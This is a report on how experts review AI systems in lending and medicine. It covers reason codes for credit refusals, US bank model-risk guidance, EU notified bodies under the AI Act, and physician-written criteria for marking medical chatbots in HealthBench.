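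They also question whether reasons should be ranked by Shapley shares. In their example, a short history and heavy card use raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and credit applications add 2.5. Shapley attribution gives 2 each to the short history and the card use, so a two-reason notice lists missed payments and applications. But correcting the card use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the card figure were a reporting error, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

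Ranking features by how much correcting each one alone would help can miss reasons for a refusal. For example, if a penalty applies when either of two things is wrong, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would count as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the lender has to choose a ranking method and justify its choice, because the law does not specify one.

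### From a feature to a reason

The last step is to word the reasons so that borrowers understand them. Credit files contain fields such as "inquiries", a count of the lenders that have looked at the file. A borrower might think this includes the times she checked her own score, so "number of recent applications for credit" is clearer. A composite score is even less clear because it combines other features. The data for a 2018 competition on explaining credit models included one, and *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) removed it before simulating a loan officer's explanations because the score made them harder to understand.

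Some reasons need an expert to question the model as well as the wording. One of Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated applicants had an account more than 24 years old, yet the age of her credit history counted against her, adding 0.40 to the gap. They had built the simulated data so that young files carried less risk when card use was high. In a real bank, a credit specialist who saw "length of credit history" on that applicant's notice would suspect a fault, since lenders normally treat a long history as a good sign. The specialist would then have to find out whether the model had learned a real pattern in how borrowers behave or an accidental one in the data. The bank could not substitute a more plausible reason, because the notice has to give the one the model used.

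Most of this work, unlike labelling, does not grow with the number of cases. A specialist can group the features, choose the comparison and write the reason codes once per model, and the bank can use them for every refusal until it changes the model.

### The 2018 FICO challenge

In December 2017, FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit score, announced a contest for outside researchers on this problem, the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. Its partners included Google, Oxford and MIT, according to Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google*. The data consisted of 10,459 records of homeowners who had applied for credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000 against their homes, with 23 features taken from credit bureau files. Entrants had to predict whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind within two years, and to explain both the whole model and individual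 predictions.

FICO also supplied expert knowledge as constraints on direction. As a feature's value rose, predicted risk could only fall for some features and only rise for others, while the rest had no constraint. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) explain that their entry kept to these constraints by dividing each feature into steps and not allowing any step to move predicted risk in the wrong direction.

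For FICO's composite score, on which higher is better, every applicant with a recorded value starts at −1.094. The model adds 0.768 for a score below 81, another 0.595 below 76, another 0.748 below 71 and another 0.782 below 64. An applicant scoring 33 gets all four additions, for a total of 1.799, while an applicant scoring 73 gets only the first two, for a total of 0.269. Training can change the size of each addition but can't make it negative, so a better score never raises the predicted risk.

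A physician editing the pneumonia model had to notice the asthma curve and then correct it. A constraint that asthma may not lower the predicted risk would have prevented the model from learning the pattern, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand. Such constraints are easier to think of in lending, where the features are few and familiar. They also keep absurd reasons off refusal notices, such as that the applicant had missed too few payments.

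A team from IBM won first place with a model of just two rules, each with three conditions. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021) report in *AI Explainability 360* that the model was 72% accurate, against about 74% for the best model of any kind. The judges, data scientists who knew the field, saw each entry's explanations without its predictions and had to work out what the model would predict. Their accuracy made up 70% of the score and their speed 30%.

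Chen and colleagues received a separate award from FICO, whose experts had assessed their entry. The entry grouped features into subscales, much as FICO scores combine categories such as payment history (35% of the score) and amounts owed (30%), and displayed the whole calculation on screen. Chen and colleagues concluded that lenders may not need opaque models to assess credit risk. The contest gives some support to this, since two short rules came within about two points of the best model. But it used only one dataset of bureau features, which experts had refined over decades, and lenders using hundreds of less familiar features might lose more by choosing simple models. The judging also measured how well data scientists could follow a model, and nobody tested whether a refused homeowner would have understood the reasons.

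### Do existing tools suffice?

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo argue for explaining complex models with existing methods. They group related features into factors and compute each factor's Shapley share of the gap between the applicant and an approved profile. They call the method's use for refusals "natural and straightforward", and the bank later applied for a patent on the procedure. The regulation leaves room for this approach because it accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of its two example methods. Strict explanation rules may discourage lenders from using more accurate models. Arya and colleagues describe a financial regulator that approached them because such models could reduce unnecessary lending risk but often went unused under existing rules.

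The most thorough outside test came from FinRegLab, a US non-profit that studies financial technology, and Stanford professors Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess. According to FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), they applied tools from seven companies, along with several free ones, to a range of lending models to find out whether the tools gave lenders the information that the law requires. In the full report, Blattner and Spiess (2023) found that some tools reliably identified features that mattered to a model's refusals, but quality varied and no tool was best for every purpose.

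Accurate reasons did not make a model easy to repair. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* reports that removing the features the explanation tools had identified as driving differences between groups of borrowers did not make the models fairer and often made them much less accurate. Software that automatically searched many alternative models did better. FinRegLab concluded that the explanation tools held promise and that guidance from regulators could make their use more consistent. The CFPB withdrew its existing guidance less than two years later.

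Critics object that the reasons are unstable, and 32% of the leading reasons did change with the comparison group. Retraining the model could also change the reasons. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) trained 100 versions of a credit card default model that differed only in their random starting points, and compared how SHAP ranked the features in each. The consistency of a feature's ranking depended on its importance. The rankings were for the whole model, not for individual applicants, so the study does not show how many people would have received different notices.

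Another complaint is that the reasons can be accurate and still unhelpful. Chen and colleagues describe two messages that a credit rating agency might send a person. In one, the agency praises her for using little of her credit, and adds "the lower the better". In the other, it warns that having fewer than five open accounts makes her look risky. She cannot tell whether to borrow more or less, although both messages may describe the score correctly.

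A reason also explains only the borrower's score, not her actual risk. Sudjianto and Burakov separate the two by measuring how much a feature changes the estimated chance of default once the rest of the record is known. If applicants with the same other details default 10% of the time, and this applicant's card borrowing raises the estimate to 20%, then it is informative. In their simulation, card borrowing accounted for 0.42 of the average refused applicant's gap in log-odds but added only 0.19 of evidence about default beyond the rest of the record, because missed payments and frequent applications were signs of the same financial stress. Listing card borrowing as a main reason was still correct, because the law requires the reasons to reflect what the lender scored.

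### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

European law requires a fuller explanation. The leading case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires for automated decisions. The Vienna court that had to enforce this finding asked the EU's Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

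According to the CJEU's press release on its 27 February 2025 ruling in case C-203/22, the company has to explain the method it really used to reach the result, clearly enough for the customer to see what personal data went into it and how. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) adds that neither publishing the algorithm nor describing every step of the calculation is enough, since most people could not follow either. The explanation has to let the person challenge the decision. The Court suggested that it might help to say how much different personal data would have changed the result.

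A US lender could give the applicant in the worked example only the reason "proportion of card limits used". An explanation of the kind the Court suggested might tell her that she was using 85% of her limits, and that at 40% her estimated risk would have been 20% instead of 38%, still above the bank's 10% maximum.

Companies often object that such details are trade secrets, and an explanation that compares one customer with others may expose the others' data. The Court ruled that a company that believes the information includes a trade secret or someone else's protected data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person sees. A country may not have a general rule that trade secrets override the right of access, which called into question a provision of Austrian data protection law. Within two weeks, Austria's data protection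 authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), had written to the trade association for financial service providers to alert its members to the judgment.

This moves part of the expert work to officials. They have to understand credit scoring to decide whether a list of weights is a valuable secret, or whether a customer needs it to challenge a refusal. Many financial authorities in the Cambridge survey reported having too little technical expertise in AI. The survey did not include data protection authorities, which have to cover every other industry as well as finance.

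The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that an agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender gives it a determining role. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive is broader and covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing. Since 20 November 2026, consumers have been able to request a clear explanation of such an assessment, human intervention and a review. The EU's AI Act gives a similar right to an explanation for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring.

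Several researchers doubt that these rights will achieve much with current tools. SmarterArticles describes three papers from 2026. A systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most of the literature meant to connect the law with explainable AI fails to do so. In another paper, the legal scholar Łukasz Górski called technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". The third, by three researchers in Germany, showed mathematically that the most popular explanation methods cannot show a person whether the decision about them was wrong. For example, a Shapley share describes what the model did with a missed payment, so it is the same even if the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name.

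A borrower needs to see the data to find that kind of error, and Colorado will require banks to show it from 1 January 2027. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to show refused applicants all the data the AI used, give them a way to correct mistakes, and disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

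## Finding qualified reviewers for bank models and medical devices

Colorado's rules will let a refused borrower correct the data a lender holds about her, but she cannot check the model that scored that data. Expert reviewers do that. US banks mostly employ their own, and government examiners look over the results. In the European Union, most makers of medical AI must pay a notified body, an organisation designated by a member state, to assess their devices before sale. In both systems, a good reviewer understands both statistics and the business or illness that the model deals with.

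### Effective challenge

On 4 April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known to bankers as SR 11-7, which covers the harm a bank can suffer when a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The guidance centers on "effective challenge", in which objective, informed people examine a model critically, find its limits and get it changed. Whether they succeed depends on their incentives, competence and influence. For example, a reviewer may overlook faults because their bonus depends on an on-time launch, or may find a serious fault but lack the influence to stop the launch.

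The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the guidance in 2017. The FDIC's version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), calls for reviewers with both technical skill and "a significant degree of familiarity with the line of business".

An invented example shows why the second requirement matters. A bank trains a model on ten years of loans to garden centres. One branch manager approved them all, lending to firms with low February balances only if she knew their spring sales were reliable. Low winter balances therefore look harmless in her records. When the bank uses the model without her, the model approves firms whose low balances are a real warning. The pneumonia model made the same kind of error about asthma.

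SR 11-7 divided validation into three parts: checking that the design makes sense, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened. Testing the garden-centre model on past loans would not reveal its fault, because the manager had screened all of them. Comparing predictions with results would reveal the fault only after new borrowers had defaulted. A reviewer who knew how the branch used to lend could find it before launch by asking how the firms got into the data.

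The FDIC also expected banks to study overrides, the cases in which staff reject a model's output. This lets banks learn from employees who don't write validation reports. If loan officers' overrides keep turning out better than the model's decisions, the model probably needs revising.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The text itself, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the phrase "effective challenge". It now assigns that challenge to "objective experts" with appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes.

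The new text no longer requires reviewers to know the line of business. The agencies mention technical knowledge and modelling expertise, and they expect the people who use the model to provide business context, mainly during development. The 2011 guidance also valued users' knowledge, but warned that users are less likely to question a model whose results suit them. The new text omits this warning. In the garden-centre example, the best-informed user is the manager, whom the model replaces.

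Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new guidance, notes that the new version also puts less weight on reviewers' independence. The old guidance detailed reporting lines, pay and reviewers' authority to challenge developers. Under the new guidance, the quality of a validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises it. The new guidance also drops the detailed advice on overrides. A bank with only a few good reviewers may benefit, since it can use them wherever they know most without setting up a separate department. But a reviewer who reports to the head of lending now has less official guidance to cite if that person wants a model approved.

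The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which are fewer than a hundred of the more than 4,000 US banks. The guidance may still be relevant to smaller banks that use many models or complex ones. Orrick gives the earlier threshold as $1 billion, which is the figure in the FDIC's version, but the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter applied to every bank it supervised, in proportion to the bank's size and use of models.

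The guidance does not cover generative AI, such as language models, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. The agencies explain in a footnote that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a neural network that scores loan applications but not a language model that reads an applicant's business plan and recommends a decision. Banks have to work out their own controls for generative and agentic systems, which have the fewest experienced reviewers.

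The guidance is also not binding, and the agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against a bank that breaks the law or whose neglect of its models amounts to an unsafe practice. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists other documents the OCC withdrew at the same time, including its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. The agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI.

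### How the rules change the number of reviewers needed

Whether a bank has enough reviewers depends on how much reviewing it has to do. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year and a full validation at some fixed interval. In an invented example, a bank has 400 models, a yearly review takes 20 hours, a full validation takes 240 hours and is done every three years, and a reviewer works 1,600 hours a year.

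| Schedule | Hours a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly review and three-yearly validation of all 400 models | 40,000 | 25 |
| The same for 100 important models, and 10 hours of monitoring for each of the other 300 | 13,000 | 8 |
| As in the row above, plus 60 generative tools at 200 hours each | 25,000 | 16 |

With 16 reviewers, this bank has a serious shortage on the first schedule, a surplus on the second and exactly enough on the third. The first schedule follows a strict reading of the old guidance, which also allowed lighter treatment of less important models. According to Orrick, banks and the OCC had both complained that people were applying the guidance more rigidly than the agencies intended, especially at community banks. The saving on the second schedule is real only if the bank has correctly identified its 100 important models, which requires someone who knows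 the business.

### Examiners and their checklists

Government examiners need some of the same expertise. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, introduced a framework that helps examiners assess the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. An executive order that autumn adopted "super intelligence" as the US government's term for AI, covering ordinary systems as well as very advanced ones.

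The OCC's (2026) framework has 16 components, including testing, privacy, vendor risk and independent challenge. It suggests ranking systems by what could go wrong and how much authority they have, rather than by how sophisticated they are. A simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. An examiner who knows banking can make that judgement without knowing how to inspect a neural network. The OCC prepared the framework with AI assistance, and a person reviewed and approved it.

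Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, stresses that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. The framework gives examiners better questions to ask, but a bank with no qualified reviewer does not violate it.

Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that in September the umbrella group for state bank regulators also published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Most of these banks have far less than $30 billion in assets, so for many of them the state examiner may be the only outsider who ever asks how their AI works.

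### Models the bank did not build

A reviewer can study an in-house model's code and data and talk to its developers, but vendors often keep their code and data secret. Under SR 26-2, the principles still apply to vendor models, and sound practice includes understanding their design, development data and performance. Where a vendor withholds the details, a bank can still compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes.

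British evidence suggests that few firms have deep knowledge of the third-party AI systems they use. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, in 2026. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 77% of respondents had deep knowledge of the AI systems they had developed themselves, while 24% had deep knowledge of those from third parties. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024.

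According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. The 24% therefore represents at most 47 firms, and about 25 if only the full questionnaire included the question. The regulators warn that differences in respondents and scope limit comparisons with earlier years, and they present the results as evidence about the participating firms, not a comprehensive assessment. The 24% may also be too high because the firms judged their own knowledge, and someone who has never seen inside a vendor's model may not know how much there is to learn.

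In the survey, 54% of respondents named applying model risk principles to vendors' models as a difficulty in governing AI, more than chose any other difficulty. A better-staffed review team would help only partly, because 34% named limited transparency as a major constraint on using third-party AI. Experts can't use their expertise on a model the vendor won't let them see, just as a fraud specialist can't use theirs to interpret component V14.

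The Bank of England's previous survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found the same problem among its 118 respondents. Only a partial understanding of the AI they used was reported by 46% of firms, while 34% reported a complete understanding. The regulators attributed the partial understanding largely to third-party models. Although 81% of the firms using AI had some explainability method, most often a ranking of features by importance, having one did not ensure that a firm fully understood its model. Outside suppliers provided 64% of the AI systems in risk and compliance, where many reviewers work.

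In the same survey, 25% of firms called a lack of talent a large constraint on their use of AI, the highest share among the non-regulatory constraints that the regulators reported in detail. This figure doesn't separate AI engineers from people who know banking. At a roundtable on model risk held by the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025), participants said that many AI teams and vendors come from outside banking and do not know how banks work. Those firms had hired people with technical skill but lacked people who also knew the business.

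Britain has begun to supervise some suppliers directly. The Treasury has designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical to the financial system, but regulators oversee only how resilient their services are. Each bank still has to judge whether a model that runs on those services is sound.

### How a notified body assesses an AI device

A notified body has more power than a bank's reviewer, because a manufacturer that needs its certificate cannot legally sell the device without it. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sets out the procedure, which would apply to a company that wanted to sell a system like the Heidelberg melanoma detector.

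The company first classifies the device by risk. Software that helps doctors diagnose is in class IIa or higher. It moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed melanoma can kill, so this company should expect one of the higher classes. All three classes need a notified body, since manufacturers can generally certify their own devices only in class I, the lowest.

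The company then applies to one notified body, which checks that its own designation covers this kind of device and that it has suitable staff. Auditors visit the company to see whether it controls its design work, handles complaints and tracks faults. Product reviewers examine the technical file, which covers the device's intended purpose, software design, risks and test results. They assess the file for every class III device and may assess only a sample of files in the lower classes. For the melanoma detector, they would want to know where the photographs came from, who labelled them and whether the test images resemble those of ordinary clinics.

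Next, clinical experts assess the company's evidence that the device works for patients. A dermatologist could point out, for example, that nearly all the test images came from people with pale skin. Someone who took no part in the assessment makes the final decision. A certificate lasts up to five years, with surveillance audits at least once a year and occasional unannounced visits. If the company makes a substantial change, such as retraining the model for a new use, it has to go back to the notified body.

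The regulation requires a product reviewer to have a degree in a relevant subject, such as medicine or engineering, and four years' experience with healthcare products or related work, including two with the kind of device or technology under review. The notified body must also have clinical experts available, on its own staff where possible. A machine-learning engineer with ten years at an online retailer does not meet the standard, and neither does a dermatologist who has only treated patients. HIPAA's privacy experts and banks' model reviewers need no set qualification.

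As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act adds requirements to this assessment but does not create a separate one. A notified body that checks medical AI against the Act must have permanent staff who know the relevant kinds of AI and data. It may also demand access to the training and test data, which would be difficult to provide for a model like the brain tumour network, whose developers never held the scans. The reviewers might need permission from dozens of hospitals to see the scans, and then a neuroradiologist to examine them.

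### Twenty of forty-four

Many notified bodies hesitated to take on assessments under the AI Act. At a conference of regulatory specialists in Brussels, panel moderator Koen Cobbaert of the manufacturer Philips cited Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, as saying that only 20 of its 44 members were interested in designation under the Act (RAPS, *Euro Convergence*, 2025).

The 20 bodies had only expressed interest, though later retellings can make it sound as if they had applied. The count dates from a time when governments had not yet appointed all of the authorities that would handle applications, and no later count has replaced it. The other 24 bodies can go on certifying devices that contain no AI, but manufacturers who want to keep using them for AI products would suffer. Cobbaert expected the work to concentrate in fewer bodies.

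On the same panel, Sarah Mathew of BSI, a notified body that has been building up AI expertise since 2021, said that data scientists and machine-learning specialists were scarce and very expensive because notified bodies compete for them with every other employer. Marco Caproni of TÜV SÜD, another large notified body, said that it was hiring software and AI specialists and teaching them about medical devices. Neither reported a shortage of doctors. Product reviewers need four years of relevant experience, so a specialist who starts with none in 2025 would qualify only in 2029, after the postponed rules take effect. Work on software in other companies' devices may count toward the four years.

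In October 2025, Team-NB warned the European Commission that a shortage of notified bodies would "massively hinder" the application of the Act, according to Taylor (2025) in *Euro Roundup*. It said that unclear rules lead manufacturers to submit incomplete applications, which need extra rounds of review. It added that the specialists the Act requires are expensive, and that very detailed rules on qualifications would increase the number of staff needed. To avoid duplicated work, Team-NB wanted officials to rely on the designations its members already have for medical devices. It also wanted them to consider compensating members for rising costs. Its members would save money under these proposals, so its account is not neutral. Its point about duplicated work is still reasonable, because the same bodies were already certifying AI devices under government supervision.

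### The postponed dates

The AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 to the uses it lists separately, such as credit scoring, and in August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the amendment addresses problems such as missing standards and delays by member states in setting up authorities.

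Standards matter because the Act sets broad goals, such as suitable data and adequate accuracy. A developer that follows an official "harmonised" standard can presume that it meets the matching requirement. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations to write these standards by April 2025. The organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

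A standard makes a reviewer's general questions specific enough to answer. Without one, two notified bodies could examine the same melanoma detector and disagree about how many images of dark skin the test set needs.

### Competent human overseers

The AI Act requires another kind of expert once a high-risk system is in use. The organisation using the system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The developer must design the system so that these people can understand its limits, interpret or reject its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Under the postponed dates, these duties will apply to credit scoring from December 2027 and to medical devices from August 2028.

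The Act sets no test or qualification for overseers. The dermatologists in the Heidelberg study went along with most of the system's wrong diagnoses, so professional training alone did not make them good at catching its errors. A hospital will probably still assume that a dermatologist is competent to oversee a melanoma detector. It could instead measure how many errors its doctors catch by occasionally including cases where it already knows the system is wrong.

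The law requires competence and authority, which resemble two of the three conditions for effective challenge. It has no clear match for the third, incentives. A loan officer with the authority to overrule a score will seldom do so if they must explain every overruling to a manager but never have to explain agreeing with the score.

### The US device regulator

The United States has no notified bodies, and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) staff review devices themselves. By mid-2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI. In February 2025 the government dismissed several hundred recently hired FDA employees, including people who worked on AI devices, and then asked many of them to return. In March, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 full-time staff from a workforce of roughly 20,000, but said that device reviewers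 and inspectors would keep their jobs.

The number of reviewers alone is a poor measure of what the agency lost. A reviewer assessing an unfamiliar AI device may need advice from a laboratory scientist or a software policy specialist, and HHS made no promise about those jobs. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa, partly to speed up reviews. Like the OCC with its framework, the FDA was using AI to help its staff regulate AI.

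The FDA let go of some experts it already had, while the European bodies, BSI and TÜV SÜD, were trying to find people they had never had. Rebuilding a staff takes longer than cutting it, though, especially if those who left found better-paid work in industry.

### Why reviews run late

The postponement of the AI Act does not prove that Europe has too few expert reviewers, though it is often taken as proof. The rules for the uses that the Act lists separately were delayed by 16 months, and those for medical devices and other products by 12. A shortage of staff at notified bodies cannot explain the longer delay, because most of the separately listed uses, including credit scoring, need no notified body and are assessed by the developer. Late standards can explain it, since a bank that assesses its own credit model needs to know what counts as compliance just as much as an outside reviewer does.

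Late standards may also have caused part of the shortage. At the Brussels conference, Nada Alkhayat of the European Commission said that standards would provide the clarity needed to train people and develop the right expertise. A notified body has little reason to hire costly specialists before it knows what they will have to check. The shortage may also have delayed the standards, because writing them requires people who know both AI and the regulated field. But the standards organisations had almost two years before their first deadline, and Cobbaert reported that the existing international standards had been heavily criticised as inadequate. Disagreement about what the standards should contain may have slowed the work as much as a lack of people to write them.

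Slow designation delayed the notified bodies more directly. Caproni said they were waiting for member states to name the authorities they would deal with, and Mathew said there was little information on how to become accredited. Designation had also been slow under the Medical Device Regulation, and only about 20 bodies had been designated when it took effect in May 2021. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028, partly because the notified bodies still lacked capacity. That experience makes Team-NB's warning more credible. It also suggests that extra time alone does not produce enough reviewers, since by 2023 the bodies had known about the regulation for six years.

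It is harder to judge whether excessive rules are to blame, but Britain offers a partial test because its banking regulators set broad principles for AI instead of detailed rules. The Bank of England (2026) summarised three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants supported this approach, and most saw no need for detailed AI rules, but their own risk departments were cautious enough to delay new systems. They attributed this to a lack of AI skills and a wish to prove full compliance to supervisors. Lighter rules had evidently not removed the delay, although concern about supervisors still contributed to it.

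Several participants thought the review method itself was at fault. Validation has traditionally meant understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, and they did not think this could continue as generative and agentic systems spread. They wanted reviewers to concentrate on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. This might ease the shortage of people who can analyse a neural network, but it would increase the need for people who know which cases to test, such as a garden centre with a low balance in February.

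Delays are also a misleading way to compare the two fields. When a notified body has no reviewer free, the device waits and the manufacturer complains. A US bank with an urgent business need can use a model before validation is complete, provided it gives closer attention to the model's limits. A shortage of bank reviewers may therefore leave models poorly checked without causing any visible delay. In the 2026 British survey, 94% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had firm-wide AI policies or principles, according to DIGIT, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

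## Using physicians, and AI in their place, to judge medical AI

The bankers who told the Bank of England that reviewers should concentrate on testing would still need people to mark the tests. Unlike a loan, a chatbot's advice about chest pain produces no clear result, so someone who knows medicine has to judge it. In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test in which a language model marks answers against criteria written by physicians. Because the criteria can be reused, any developer can now run the test without hiring a doctor. Language models have also learned from a great deal of medical writing. Together these developments are the strongest challenge to the idea that medical AI has to wait for scarce experts.

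### Marking with physicians' criteria

A survey, *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries worked on HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations. They wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a similar Chinese test. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, so a response gains points for useful content and loses them for harmful content. Its score is

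$$s = \frac{\sum_i p_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the number of points for criterion *i*, and *m<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. The denominator adds up only the positive points.

In an invented example, a man writes that his father has crushing chest pain and asks whether an antacid would help. A response gets 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 5 for explaining what to do while waiting. It loses 8 for suggesting that he wait to see whether the antacid works. A response that mentions the ambulance and what to do while waiting scores 15 out of 20, or 75%. If it also suggests trying the antacid first, it scores 35%. But a response that asks about other symptoms and explains what to do while waiting scores 50% even if it never mentions an ambulance. *ClinConsensus* avoids this by setting a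 threshold for how much a response must cover, so that minor points cannot make up for a missing essential one.

To mark a response, a program sends OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the conversation, the response and one criterion, asks whether the response meets it, and repeats this for every criterion. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) extended the physicians' work this way, using HealthBench to mark 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google shows above search results against 41,180 criteria in all. A physician taking one minute per criterion would have needed almost 690 hours.

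### Where physicians disagree

OpenAI also collected physicians' own marks, so that others could check the grader against them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these marks from 186 of the physicians. The marks cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one of 34 general criteria. Exactly two physicians, who saw only the text, marked nearly every case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

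Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right that often but useless. HealthBench therefore uses macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", on which that grader would score about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians, and the researchers who marked Google's summaries got 0.707 when they repeated the check on a sample. In *MeditronFO* (2026), physicians scored 0.672 when marked against one another.

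This makes GPT-4.1 about as good as one more physician, which is a lower standard than it sounds. If every case has a right answer and each physician independently gets 13% of them wrong, two physicians will agree on about 77% of cases, close to the HealthBench figure. A perfect grader would agree with each physician on 87%. A grader that agrees with physicians only as often as they agree with one another would therefore make about as many mistakes as they do. A single grader may also make the same mistake every time.

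Borgohain and Mariathas studied why physicians disagreed. Which physician was marking explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so few were consistently harsh or lenient. The criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, and neither the medical specialty nor the wording helped much to predict it. Missing information was the clearest predictor. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left something out, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Better-described cases might therefore reduce disagreement more than extra physicians would, although this factor explained only about 3% of the variation. No physician marked the same case twice, so it is unknown how often they would have changed their own marks.

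Small disagreements between physicians about individual criteria add up when they score a whole answer. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a version of HealthBench that clinicians reviewed for use in Japan, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, but their total scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.235 on a scale where full marks are 1. These differences matter little in an average over thousands of answers, but a hospital could not rely on one physician's score to decide whether a single answer was good enough.

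Physicians' criteria have drawn criticism too. *GAPS* (2025) objects that people chose and weighted HealthBench's criteria without linking them to medical evidence. It instead generates criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. *LiveMedBench* (2026) also uses machine-written criteria, and physicians approved them with near-perfect agreement (0.89, where 1 is perfect). But physicians reviewing a list of criteria may not notice what is missing from it.

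### Scores in 2026

Models improved quickly on HealthBench. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that in September 2024 physicians could improve a model's answers by editing them. By April 2025, OpenAI's newest models outscored physicians working without help. The survey of medical models reports that average scores had doubled within a year, but fell by a third under worst-case scoring, which counts a model's worst attempt.

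HealthBench has since become less useful for comparing models. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) ran eight current models on it, from small ones to flagships, and dropped it because the scores varied too little to tell the models apart. Developers therefore need harder tests to compare the best models, and writing those tests again takes experts.

HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, has 525 cases based on the questions clinicians ask at work. According to the abstract reproduced in Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional*, at least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each case, and OpenAI chose cases that its own best models found difficult. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4, running in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored 59.0 at launch, while physicians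 with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. Vellum, a software company, lists 63.4 for the newer GPT-6 Astra and 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

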